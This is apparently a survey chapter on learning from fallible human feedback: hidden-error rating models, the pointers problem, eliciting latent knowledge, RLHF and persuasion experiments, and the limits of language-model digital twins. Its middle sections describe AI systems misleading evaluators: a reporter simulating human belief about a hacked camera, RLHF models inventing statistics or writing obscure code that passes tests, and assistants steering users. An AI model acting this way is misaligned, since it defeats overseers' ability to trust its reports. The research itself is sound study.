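Suppose η is zero. If two answers differ in value by Δ = 0.1 and attention is 1, the log odds of choosing the better answer are 0.1. The log odds are the same if the answers differ by 10 but evaluators barely notice the difference, with attention of 0.01. In both cases people choose the better answer about 52.5 per cent of the time. Xing describes the first comparison as hard because close and the second as hard because hidden, and standard reward learning treats them alike. More comparisons of the same kind don't help to distinguish the two cases, because the data depend only on the product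 of attention and difference.

Other evidence about the evaluator can help. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that people's response times gave information about the size of the difference that their choices did not. Asking an evaluator a direct question, such as "Does this program have a security hole?", gives evidence about their beliefs separate from the rating, and the modeller can check the answer against the code. The modeller could also use the answers to adapt the foundation model, though people asked about security holes will probably start looking for them and so stop being typical evaluators.

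### Stable evaluators

Lang and colleagues model a single evaluator with fixed values and no memory. Whatever this evaluator believes, each answer they see has one apparent value, and their comparisons between answers must be consistent with those values. For example, if the log odds of preferring A to B are 0.1 and of preferring B to C are 0.5, the log odds of preferring A to C must be 0.6.

Real comparisons break this rule. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found that votes around cycles of models were more inconsistent than sampling noise could explain. No single score for each model could produce these inconsistencies. They could arise if people notice the flaws in an answer when it appears beside one rival but not beside another, or because the website pools votes from people with different values or beliefs.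 A belief model for such data would need several evaluators, or beliefs about one answer that depend on the answer next to it.

A standard model can rank answers in the wrong order even when most evaluators are right about each pair. In an example that follows Xing's, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. The log odds that an evaluator prefers the better answer are 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C, because only the last difference is easy to see. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the model scores each answer by roughly the average of its log odds against all three, counting zero against itself. A scores 0.07, B scores 0.13 and C scores −0.2, so the model ranks B above A although a majority prefers A.

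People's beliefs also change while they evaluate. Someone who discovers one hidden error will trust the next log that shows no errors less, so a B that described them before the discovery is out of date afterwards. A single average B would treat them as more sceptical than they were at first and more trusting than they were later. Evaluators' predictions can also be wrong in ways that seeing the system's work wouldn't fix. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes between the missing observations that Lang and colleagues study and people's wrong predictions about what will happen to them after the interaction ends. A belief model could include expected outcomes among its features, but their true values would then depend on events that hadn't yet happened when the person gave the rating.

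### What has been tried

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to test Lang and Forré's foundation-model proposal. The closest evidence is still the simulated installation tasks, in which the researchers specified the beliefs themselves. A first test with people could use programs with known vulnerabilities. One group would rate the programs without help, and another would rate them with every vulnerability marked. The modeller would fit the weights to the unaided ratings, then check whether the corrected values were closer to the second group's ratings than the raw ratings were. If they were not, the modeller could ask the unaided group which vulnerabilities they had noticed, to find out whether the belief model or the assumption of linear values was at fault.

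Lang and colleagues also mention ways to reduce the need for a belief model. Developers could pay for a few evaluations in which people see everything and combine them with many cheaper, partial ones. Evaluators could also question the AI system about what it did, though a system trained on their mistaken judgements might learn to tell them what they would have believed anyway. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a result of this kind for evaluators whose mistakes follow a pattern that the system can learn. With questioning, developers would not have to model the human's beliefs, but they would have to understand the system's beliefs and translate them into concepts that people use.

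## Acting for people whose concepts and facts differ from the AI's

Questioning an AI system about its work helps only if the answers use concepts that people share. The same difficulty arises when a system acts on someone's behalf, because the person's wishes refer to the world as they understand it, and the system may represent the world quite differently.

### The pointers problem

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in a country that the pictures barely cover. People miss it and rank that world as high as one without a genocide. If they see some mass graves and rank that world low, the AI may learn only that they prefer killings to stay out of the news.

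This is the mistake that Lang and colleagues analysed, in which feedback reflects how good things look. But Wentworth points out that an AI could know everything that happened and still have a problem. Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. Merely convincing them that ghosts are happy would not satisfy that wish, and since there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would.

In Wentworth's formal version, a person has a causal model of the world, and most of its variables are latent. The person's utility, u, measures how good a state of affairs is, and it depends on those latent variables. The person chooses the action a that maximises

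Σ P_person(x | a) × u(x)

where x describes the world in the person's concepts. An AI has its own model, P_AI(y | a), where y describes the world in the AI's concepts. One way to put its better predictions at the person's service would be to maximise

Σ P_AI(y | a) × u(f(y))

where f translates the AI's descriptions into the person's concepts. The pointers problem is to find f and to explain what would make it correct.

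Suppose an AI with modern medical knowledge had to help a physician in 1700. He wants his patients free of fever and consumption, and he wants their humours (the four fluids he thinks govern health) in balance.

| What the physician wants | Closest match in the AI's model | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| No fever | Body temperature below about 38°C | Nearly exact |
| No consumption | Mostly tuberculosis, plus some lung cancers and other wasting diseases | Rough |
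| Humours in balance | Nothing | None |

For consumption, f must either include or exclude lung cancer, a question the physician has never faced. For the humours, the AI could aim at health instead if he wants balance for the sake of health, but it has nothing to aim at if he values balance for itself. An AI that only looked for whatever best predicts his approval might choose "he hears no coughing" as its goal and give everyone a cough suppressant.

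Wentworth considers asking people to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results. This would work for perfect reasoners with accurate models, but real people can't work out all the consequences, their models may predict the wrong ones, and some actions may not fit into their models at all, as genetic engineering would not fit into the physician's. Watching people's choices can also miss things they care about, such as the happiness of strangers whom they will never affect.

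If the AI uses the person's model of the world, its predictions may be wrong, but its own model may not include the things the person values.

### Finding the translation

Wentworth thinks that at least some concepts correspond to something outside the person's head. Trees resemble one another, so examining one gives information about the others, and even an alien could notice that. His later research on "natural abstractions" pursues this idea (Filan 2022, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*). If it is right, f should be easy to find for trees and diamonds, but harder for the physician's "consumption", which groups together diseases that have little in common except how they look.

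Another reply is that a capable AI will understand ordinary language, so it can learn what people mean by asking them. Language models have made this much more plausible than it was in 2020. But two speakers can use the same word for different things. Newton's gravity is a force, while Einstein's is the curvature of spacetime. Similarly, someone who asks for a fusion power generator takes ordinary safety for granted, but the AI's concept of one might include only what makes fusion efficient.

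Also, even if an AI understands a request, its training may not reward fulfilling it. Suppose training rewards an AI whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it if the AI gives them a good generator design. The AI could understand the request perfectly and still hand over a design with side effects that the person will discover only after pressing the button.

A third reply is that people revise their own concepts. Sailors who learned that whales are not fish could go on caring about whales. The right translation may therefore be the one that a person would accept after learning what the AI has learned. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates several related problems that different readers have taken to be the main one. For this reply, the main problem is working out what people would accept, so f depends on how they think beliefs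 ought to change.

### A wish that rests on a false belief

A person and an AI may share concepts but disagree about the facts. Henrik asks an AI assistant to sell his house by the sea because he thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of flooding in the next ten years, while the assistant puts the chance at 2 per cent. Suppose staying is worth 10 to him if the house stays dry and −90 if it floods, and moving is worth 0. By his estimate, staying is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, so he should sell. By the assistant's estimate, staying is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 90 = 8, so he should stay.

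One reason to act on Henrik's belief as he holds it is that he has authority over his own house and can check that the assistant did what he asked. Another is that the assistant may be wrong, for example because its data leave out a sea wall that he has watched crumble. An AI that believed the moon was made of blue cheese could make terrible plans for people even if it understood their values perfectly.

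The assistant can act on Henrik's beliefs and still use what it knows, because his beliefs include beliefs about the assistant. Suppose he thinks there is a 0.9 chance that its flood estimates are reliable, and would otherwise keep his own estimate of 0.5. If the assistant estimates the risk at 0.02, he should put it at 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068. Staying is better when the risk is below 0.1, so he should stay. If he gave the assistant only a 0.5 chance of being reliable, his estimate would be 0.26 and he should still sell. An AI therefore loses little by acting on a person's beliefs when the person trusts it as much as it deserves.

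The case for acting on the corrected belief is that Henrik's real aim is to avoid a flood. If the assistant quietly sells his house, he loses a home he loves because of a mistake the assistant could have corrected in one sentence. Correction is easiest to justify when the fact is plain and there is no time to ask, as when a cook reaches for bleach, thinking it is vinegar. But if a system may override any request that it thinks rests on a false belief, people are protected only as long as its own beliefs are right. They also cannot easily tell a justified override from a mistaken one.

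The third option is to act on the view Henrik would reach with accurate information and time to reflect. After learning the true risk, he might say that he wants to move anyway because he is lonely, and that the flood was a reason he could give his children. Neither calculation would have uncovered that. The weakness of this option is that nobody can observe his reflection, so the AI has to predict it. The prediction may depend on which arguments the AI imagines Henrik hearing first and on what its developers count as thinking well.

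When there is time, the assistant can tell Henrik its estimate, explain where it comes from and ask him what he wants. Most of the difference between the three options then disappears, because he corrects his own belief and reflects for himself. Choosing among them is much harder when an AI makes thousands of decisions for someone, or when that person can't follow the reasons.

### Aligning AI with people's beliefs

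One proposal is to align AI with people's beliefs about what is right rather than with the goals their behaviour reveals. The AI would help a smoker quit if he thinks he should. It would learn these beliefs over a long period from a few human caretakers, much as a young animal imprints on its mother. It would then try to reduce the gap between the world and the caretakers' beliefs about how it is and how it should be. If the caretakers were wrong about a fact that couldn't be changed, the AI would correct their belief.

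This proposal has the advantage that people can state and discuss their beliefs. But the AI can close a gap between beliefs and the world by changing either one. If the caretakers think a polluted river should be clean, the AI can clean it or persuade them that the pollution is acceptable. Persuasion will often be easier, so the proposal needs a separate rule against it.

Religion is a harder case, and a common one, since most people are religious. Many of them think that what matters most happens after death, and an AI can get no feedback on whether anyone has reached heaven. But much of religious life is easy to translate into the AI's concepts. An assistant can order halal food by following rules about ingredients and slaughter, without any view about God. It can't translate "please God" in the same way, because people disagree about what pleases God and whether God exists.

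None of the three options settles such disagreements:

- Acting on beliefs as people hold them works until they conflict, for example when a missionary wants help converting a neighbour who wants to be left alone.
- Acting on corrected beliefs requires someone to decide which religion, if any, is correct. If the developers were mostly secular, believers could reasonably see the result as indoctrination.
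- Acting on beliefs after reflection requires agreement about how to reflect. Some people would say that good reasoning includes faith and tradition, and others that it would lead people to abandon them.

Leaving beliefs alone is also risky. An assistant that treated a user's faith as fixed might filter out anything that casts doubt on it, and so lock in a belief the user would otherwise have questioned.

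Doctors in many countries respect an adult Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion, but courts often authorise one for a child. These decisions depend on who bears the consequences and who is able to consent, so nobody has to decide whether the religious belief is true. An AI could follow a similar rule for choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, but this would not settle shared decisions, such as what schools should teach.

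### The vault and the diamond

To correct Henrik or help him reflect, an assistant has to report the information it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, by Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) of the Alignment Research Center, is about how to train an AI system to do this. The center's announcement of the work, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. This is close to Wentworth's problem, but Christiano and colleagues concentrate on plain facts that people would understand if told.

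"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted video, and the system carries out actions whose videos look good to them. Many of the plans are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old picture, and the video would still look perfect.

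To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. So Christiano and colleagues consider adding a second part, the reporter, which can read the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers truthfully in complicated ones.

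Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents about the diamond into human concepts. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted video to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Where the diamond is | Human's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: quiet night | In the room | In the room | In the room | In the room |
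| Training: clumsy theft on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Training: glare hides the diamond | In the room | Gone | In the room | Gone |
| Later: thief hacks the camera | Gone | In the room | Gone | In the room |

The reporters can't be told apart in the first two rows. In the third, the simulator scores better, because training treats the human's mistake as the right answer. If people mislabelled 20 of 1,000 training cases, the translator would match 980 labels and the simulator all 1,000. The difference between them matters most in the fourth row, where training can no longer correct it.

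An accurate model of the supervisors' beliefs makes this problem worse. A reporter with a crude model of people would often guess their answers wrongly and score badly in training, while one with a good model would not. If the same system also chooses the plans, predicting people's beliefs more accurately helps it find plans they will wrongly approve.

Lang and Forré's adapted foundation model would be exactly the component needed for a human simulator. They would also give it the full record of events. Without that record, even a perfect model of the guards' beliefs would only output that the diamond is safe.

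### Attempts to rule out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues test each idea with a game in which a builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker looks for any conceivable case where that training could still produce a bad reporter.

The builder might ask one person to operate the vault and fool another, then label the data with what really happened. A reporter that copied the fooled observer would give wrong answers on this data. But a better simulator that checked for every trick a human might think of would pass this training and still miss tampering that relied on physics unknown to people. If AI assistants taught people more physics, people would understand more tricks, though perhaps not all the tricks the predictor can represent.

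The builder might instead penalise complicated reporters, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of a person while the translator needs only a mapping from one set of concepts to another. But that mapping may keep getting longer as the predictor grows, and the model of a person stays the same size, so past some point the penalty would favour the simulator.

A subtler idea is to penalise a reporter for relying on the finished video. The translator could answer as soon as the predictor works out where the diamond is, whereas the simulator seems to need the video that people will see. The breaker's counterexample is a thief who hacks the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to notice. Once the camera is hacked, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still uncertain. The simulator, which reports what people will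 believe, could therefore answer before the translator.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another approach, rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. If two worlds produce the same video but the diamond is safe in only one, a reporter that simulates a human's judgment of the video gives the same answer for both. The approach looks promising, though a reporter could also earn this reward by varying its answers for irrelevant reasons.

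These counterexamples show that none of the methods is guaranteed to work, but not that training would usually produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training, and they think the translator is plausibly the more natural one. They focus on the worst case because a method that works on today's systems might fail on much more capable ones with little warning.

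### Whether approval teaches models to convince people

Lang and colleagues' account of deceptive inflation shows that a system can benefit from its supervisors' mistakes without fully simulating the supervisors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known experiment to look for this with real evaluators, and its results are disputed.

Wen and colleagues trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge whether the answers were correct, allowing three minutes per question and ten per program. The table shows how often the judges accepted wrong answers, counting only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

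| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, people's votes on chatbot answers | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Questions, people's judgements of similar answers | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

The models' answers barely became more accurate. Some of the trained models invented statistics or quoted selectively. Their programs became harder to read but passed the few tests that the judges wrote. The programming result is weaker evidence about human approval because the reward came from two simple tests that Wen and colleagues chose to imitate how people check programs.

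In the blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the original paper's code that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs for one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claim. They acknowledge that this evidence is partial, but argue that the bugs are enough to put the paper's conclusions in doubt.

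Chandna and colleagues also say they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. Other evidence supports this claim. For example, *Machine Bullshit* measured a rise in unsupported positive claims after RLHF. But the argument that approval training makes models better at fooling evaluators currently rests more on theory than on experiments with people.

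### AI systems against expert persuaders

There is much stronger evidence that AI systems can change people's beliefs when instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

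In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, were instructed to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders could win bonuses, up to £1,000 for the best in most groups.

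| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. It did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

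The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second to write, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75 per cent for the number of accurate claims alone. The limit changed speed, length and number of claims together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects.

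Participants were also poor at detecting falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had lied. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised donations by 21.3 per cent of the bonus and professional canvassers by 6.6 per cent.

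Most of the effect on attitudes faded. When the researchers surveyed 2,782 people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. They found no lasting effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not carry over to a doctor or a friend whom people already trust.

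These experiments measured how well AI systems can persuade people when instructed to, not whether they try to do so unprompted. They also suggest that a system can change a person's beliefs without a detailed model of them, since presenting many claims worked well on most groups. For someone like Henrik, this undermines the calculation that relies on his trust in the assistant, because a conversation could raise that trust from 0.5 to 0.9 without making the assistant's flood estimates any more reliable.

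### Helping someone reason or steering them

Every persuader in the first three experiments had a fixed position and would have argued for it whether or not it was right, so even a list of true claims from them was a biased sample. A listener who knew this should discount the list. By Bayes' rule, if someone could have produced an equally convincing list for either side, the list's existence is not evidence for either.

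This suggests that we can distinguish help from steering by asking whether the conversation would have gone differently if the facts had been different. An assistant that tells Henrik the flood risk is 2 per cent is helping him if it would have said 40 per cent had the data shown that. An assistant trying to prevent the sale, perhaps because its developer earns money from his home insurance, might steer him by showing him only genuine pictures of houses that have stayed dry for a century.

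Developers could test for the difference with people who are wrong in opposite directions. If some think the risk is 50 per cent and others think it is zero, good help should move both groups towards 2 per cent. An assistant that steers people towards staying would lower the first group's estimate but leave the second group's mistake uncorrected. Testing only people like Henrik would not reveal the difference, because both assistants would reduce his fear of a flood.

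All advice steers people, because an adviser has to choose what to mention and in what order, but some choices are easier to defend than others. An assistant can give the strongest reason against its own conclusion. It can also leave people time to check its claims, which is difficult when dozens arrive within minutes. Finally, it can explain how it chose what to say, and a person who objects to that explanation has good grounds to think the assistant was steering them improperly.

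Teaching someone to weigh evidence is less intrusive than pushing them towards a conclusion, though it isn't neutral. A believer who thinks revelation is a source of knowledge may see a lesson in weighing evidence as an attack on their faith. In that case, the assistant should at least say what it is doing and let them decline.

Training can erase these distinctions if it rewards an assistant for how much users say they learned. If people feel they have learned as much from false claims as from true ones, the assistant could get as much reward by inventing facts as by finding them. Developers would do better to reward it for making users' beliefs more accurate, on questions whose answers the developers can check independently.

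## Testing predictions of individual answers

Developers who want to reward an assistant for making people's beliefs more accurate need to know what those people believed before the conversation. They can ask, or use a model that predicts each person's answer. A prediction helps only if it contains information about the person, and a high accuracy score doesn't show that it does.

Suppose five people estimate the chance that their tap water is safe to drink, and answer 60, 70, 80, 70 and 70 per cent. A model that always predicts 70 misses by 10, 0, 10, 0 and 0 points, an average error of 4. On a scale from 0 to 100 that is 96 per cent accuracy, although the model contains no information about any of the five. A second model predicts 45, 55, 65, 55 and 55. It misses by 15 points every time, so its accuracy is 85 per cent, but it correctly identifies the most worried and the most confident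 person.

The first model predicts the item mean, the average human answer to the question. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that used language models as stand-ins for human respondents and presented the results favourably. By their criteria, 35 compared only averages or other group-level results, 11 also compared the spread of answers, and six compared predictions with each person's answers to several questions. None of the six reported how well the item mean would have predicted those answers.

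Correlations can mislead in the same way. Nearly everyone thinks it more likely that their water is safe than that ghosts exist, so a model that predicts the average answer to each question (the item mean) will correlate with almost anyone's answers. In one dataset that Ahn and colleagues examined, a model's predictions correlated at 0.350, on average, with a participant's answers across questions, while the item means correlated at 0.415. To find out whether a model can tell people apart, researchers have to compute the correlation across people, one question at a time.

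### Separating a person's view from noise

A model might fail to predict how people differ from the average because it lacks information about them or because the differences are partly random. No model could predict the random part, but researchers can estimate its size by asking the same people the same questions twice.

An answer has three parts:

answer = item mean + stable deviation + noise

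Say the item mean for the tap water question is 70, and Rosa answers 85 in March and 81 in April. Her deviations are +15 and +11. Neither answer alone shows how much of the difference lasts, but the answers of many people like Rosa do. Write a person's two deviations as d₁ = s + e₁ and d₂ = s + e₂, where s is the stable part and e₁ and e₂ are noise. If the noise on each occasion is unrelated to everything else, the two deviations share only s, and

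correlation(d₁, d₂) = Var(s) / [Var(s) + Var(e)]

where Var is the variance, a measure of how widely a quantity varies between people. If Var(s) is 60 and Var(e) is 40, the correlation is 0.6. Even a perfect model of everyone's stable views could then explain only 60 per cent of the variance in the deviations on one occasion.

Ahn and colleagues made this calculation with Twin-2K-500, the dataset behind Toubia and colleagues' digital twins. They used 49 questions that participants had answered twice, typically about four weeks apart. The correlation was 0.612, so 61.2 per cent of the variance in deviations was stable and 38.8 per cent was noise. The noise includes real changes of mind as well as careless answers, because the calculation can't distinguish between them. If participants remembered and repeated their first answers, the stable share would look larger than it was.

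The stable part, 61.2 points in total, has two components. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, and this general tendency accounted for 6.4 points. The other 54.8 points were specific to particular questions, as when someone trusts tap water more than most people do but vaccines less. A model of an evaluator's beliefs depends mainly on the question-specific component, because it has to predict what the evaluator thinks about a particular program or answer.

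### How much of a person the models capture

To score a model on individual differences, Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average human answer to each question from every person's answer and every prediction. They then correlated the resulting differences across all people and questions, and squared the correlation to get the share of variance in people's deviations that the predictions can explain. They applied this to four public datasets, using the predictions or models that the original researchers had released. For the accuracy comparison, they predicted each person's answer with the average answer of other participants.

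| Dataset and model | Model's accuracy (%) | Item mean's accuracy (%) | Variance in deviations explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' new studies of Twin-2K-500 participants, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4 |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3 |
| American National Election Studies 2016, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8 |
| SocSci210 studies left out of training, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8 |

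The datasets use different definitions of accuracy, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In every row the item mean was more accurate than the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points. In this reconstruction, Toubia and colleagues' twins were 89.0 per cent as accurate as the participants' own second answers, close to the published figure, and the item mean was 92.6 per cent as accurate as those answers.

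The models did use some information about individuals. When Ahn and colleagues matched each person in Peng and colleagues' studies with somebody else's predictions, 10,000 times, the share of variance explained fell from 4.4 per cent to at most 0.04 per cent. But the personal information was small, and errors in guessing the average outweighed it. In these studies, the model's average prediction for a question was typically 8.6 points away from the human average on a scale from 0 to 100.

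The twins' 5.3 per cent is about a tenth of the 61.2 per cent that is predictable in principle, so noise accounts for less than half of what they miss. On the question-specific part, the twins recovered about 10 per cent of the stable differences, while a participant's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58 per cent. The twins did better on the general tendency to answer high or low, recovering 32 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the earlier answer.

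Only Twin-2K-500 has repeated answers, so the ceiling for the other datasets is unknown. Ahn and colleagues assumed that 61.2 per cent of the variance was stable in Peng and colleagues' studies, as in Twin-2K-500. Under that assumption, the model recovered 9 per cent of the question-specific part. If only 40 per cent of the variance were stable, the same predictions would have recovered about 16 per cent. In both cases, the predictions miss most of the stable differences between people.

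### Beliefs, preferences and identities

Few of these questions are about what people believe to be true. The four items from the election study cover party, ideology, patriotism and interest in politics. GPT-3's predictions explained 21 per cent of the variance in ideology and 19 per cent in party, but only 5 per cent in political interest and almost none in patriotism. The model had the participant's other answers, and party and ideology are easy to infer from each other, so the ideology score, the highest in the table, depends heavily on the links between opinions that Converse called constraint.

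One task in Twin-2K-500 allows a rough comparison between preferences and beliefs. Participants gave a preference by saying how much they supported each of ten policies, then a belief about a matter of fact by estimating what percentage of the public supported it. Each figure in the table is a percentage of the variance in deviations for that set of questions.

| Questions | Stable and question-specific | Recovered by the person's earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
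|---|---|---|---|
| Own support for ten policies | 55.7 | 38.8 | 13.4 |
| Estimated public support for them | 33.9 | 15.8 | 1.5 |
| The other 29 questions | 49.7 | 25.6 | 0.4 |

The twins recovered roughly a quarter of what was stable and specific in people's own policy views, far more than they did elsewhere, and about a twentieth for beliefs about what the public thinks. Some people consistently think policies are more popular than others do. This tendency accounted for 18.9 per cent of the variance, of which the twins recovered 0.4 points.

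The two sets of questions used different scales, one with five options and the other a slider from 0 to 100, so the gap may not come entirely from the difference between preferences and beliefs. But one would expect such a gap if the twins were relying on political leaning. Knowing that someone is a conservative helps a good deal in predicting which policies they favour, but little in predicting how popular they think those policies are. The other 29 questions came largely from experiments on judgement and choice, and a person's recorded opinions may have little connection to these.

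### Richer records, regression and fine-tuning

Giving the model more information about a person improved its predictions slightly. In Peng and colleagues' studies, GPT-4.1 explained 0.1 per cent of the variance in deviations with no description of the person, 2.2 per cent with a demographic profile and 4.4 per cent with the full survey record. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, rising from 73.4 per cent with no description to 74.8 per cent with the full record, according to Kinzinger and Hartmann's account of the results. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models did no better than GPT-4.1, explaining 2.2 to 3.4 per cent with the full record.

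To find out how well the records could predict answers, Ahn and colleagues used ridge regression, a standard method that predicts an answer as a weighted sum of facts about the person and penalises large weights. For each question, they fitted the weights to some participants' answers and tested them on others. The regression explained 9.0 per cent of the variance in Peng and colleagues' studies, about twice as much as the language model, and 15.4 per cent in Twin-2K-500, about three times as much.

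The records therefore contain personal information that the twins did not turn into correct predictions. The regression had an advantage because it learned which facts mattered from other people's answers to the same question, while the language model had to infer this from general knowledge. The result suggests that developers who can put a question to a few hundred people should try a regression before simulating everyone else, although in Twin-2K-500 the regression captured only a quarter of what was predictable in principle. The result doesn't show that language models are worse than regression at new questions, where there are no answers to fit a regression to.

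Fine-tuning on human answers made predictions of individuals worse. After Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier Twin-2K-500 answers, the spread of its predictions for a typical question rose from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread. But the question-specific variance it recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 points, and the gap between its average predictions and the human averages grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points. A more realistic spread doesn't help to predict individuals if the varied answers are assigned to the wrong people. The question-specific variance recovered by Toubia and colleagues' fine-tuned twins also fell, from 5.7 points to 0.5.

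Fine-tuned models can also do better on the studies used to train them than on new ones. One version of Kolluri and colleagues' model, trained to give real answers a high probability, explained 7.6 per cent of the variance in its training studies but 0.7 per cent in unseen studies. GPT-4o mini, without this training, explained 1.8 per cent in the unseen studies, as did another version of the model trained to prefer a person's real answer to someone else's.

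### People who differ from the average

Predicting the average reduces accuracy only slightly for typical people but greatly for unusual ones. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, tested this with 125 Facebook users who had taken a personality test and whose posts were in a public dataset. They gave a language model all of each user's posts and had it answer a 60-question personality questionnaire as that user. The questionnaire scores five traits, such as openness to new experience, on a scale from 1 to 5.

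The researchers compared the models with several methods that ignore the user. Their main baseline was a random draw from the scores of a large population, but always guessing the population mean does better and also needs no personal information. If a trait has a standard deviation of 0.7 and a roughly bell-shaped distribution, random draws miss by 0.79 on average and the mean by 0.56. A more informative comparison was the same model answering the questionnaire without the user's posts. On openness, with one question per prompt, Gemma's error was 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without them, while GPT-4's was 0.50 with them and 0.58 without. The posts made a large difference in a few cases, such as Llama's agreeableness scores, where the error fell from 1.33 to 0.68, but they often made little or none.

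GPT-4's overall error on openness was 0.50, but this also varied widely between users. The error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that described nearly everyone as open would produce this pattern.

When Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models a user's true trait scores in place of the posts, GPT-4's questionnaire answers matched low, middling and high scorers on extraversion and neuroticism, but less clearly on the other traits. The smaller models often gave answers closer to the average for people with very high or low scores. The difficulty therefore lies partly in acting on a description of an unusual person, and better descriptions alone would not remove it.

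The sample is small and the models are old; the newest is an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The questions are also about how people see themselves, which is very different from what they believe about the world. But the pattern matters for a belief model, because its main use is to represent people whose beliefs the system would not otherwise expect.

### When predictions can replace asking people

A model that predicts individuals badly might still let researchers survey fewer people. Wang and colleagues worked out when this is possible. They call predictions statistically substitutable for some of the human answers if an estimate from the remaining answers plus the predictions is still valid and at least as precise as one from the full human sample.

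The method they use, called prediction-powered inference, never treats a prediction as an answer. Researchers ask n people the question and also predict their answers, then add predictions for N other people whom they don't ask. The estimate of the average is

λ × (average prediction for the N people) + average of (answer − λ × prediction) for the n people

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the predictions count. Suppose the twins put the average confidence in tap water at 80 in both groups, and the people who were asked average 70. With λ = 1 the estimate is 80 + (70 − 80) = 70, so the real answers remove the twins' optimism.

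Removing the error in the average doesn't make the estimate more precise. For that, the predictions have to be higher for people whose real answers are higher. With the best choice of λ, the variance of the estimate falls by at most

ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between predictions and answers across people. With unlimited predictions, n/N is close to zero and the saving is ρ². A correlation of 0.2 therefore saves 4 per cent, so that 960 people do the work of 1,000. Halving the human sample would take a correlation of about 0.71.

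When the number of predictions is limited, they replace fewer respondents. At the same correlation of 0.2, researchers who asked 970 people would need predictions for 2,910 others to match the precision of asking 1,000. They would also need a detailed record for each of those 2,910, and Wang and colleagues' calculation leaves out the cost of collecting these records.

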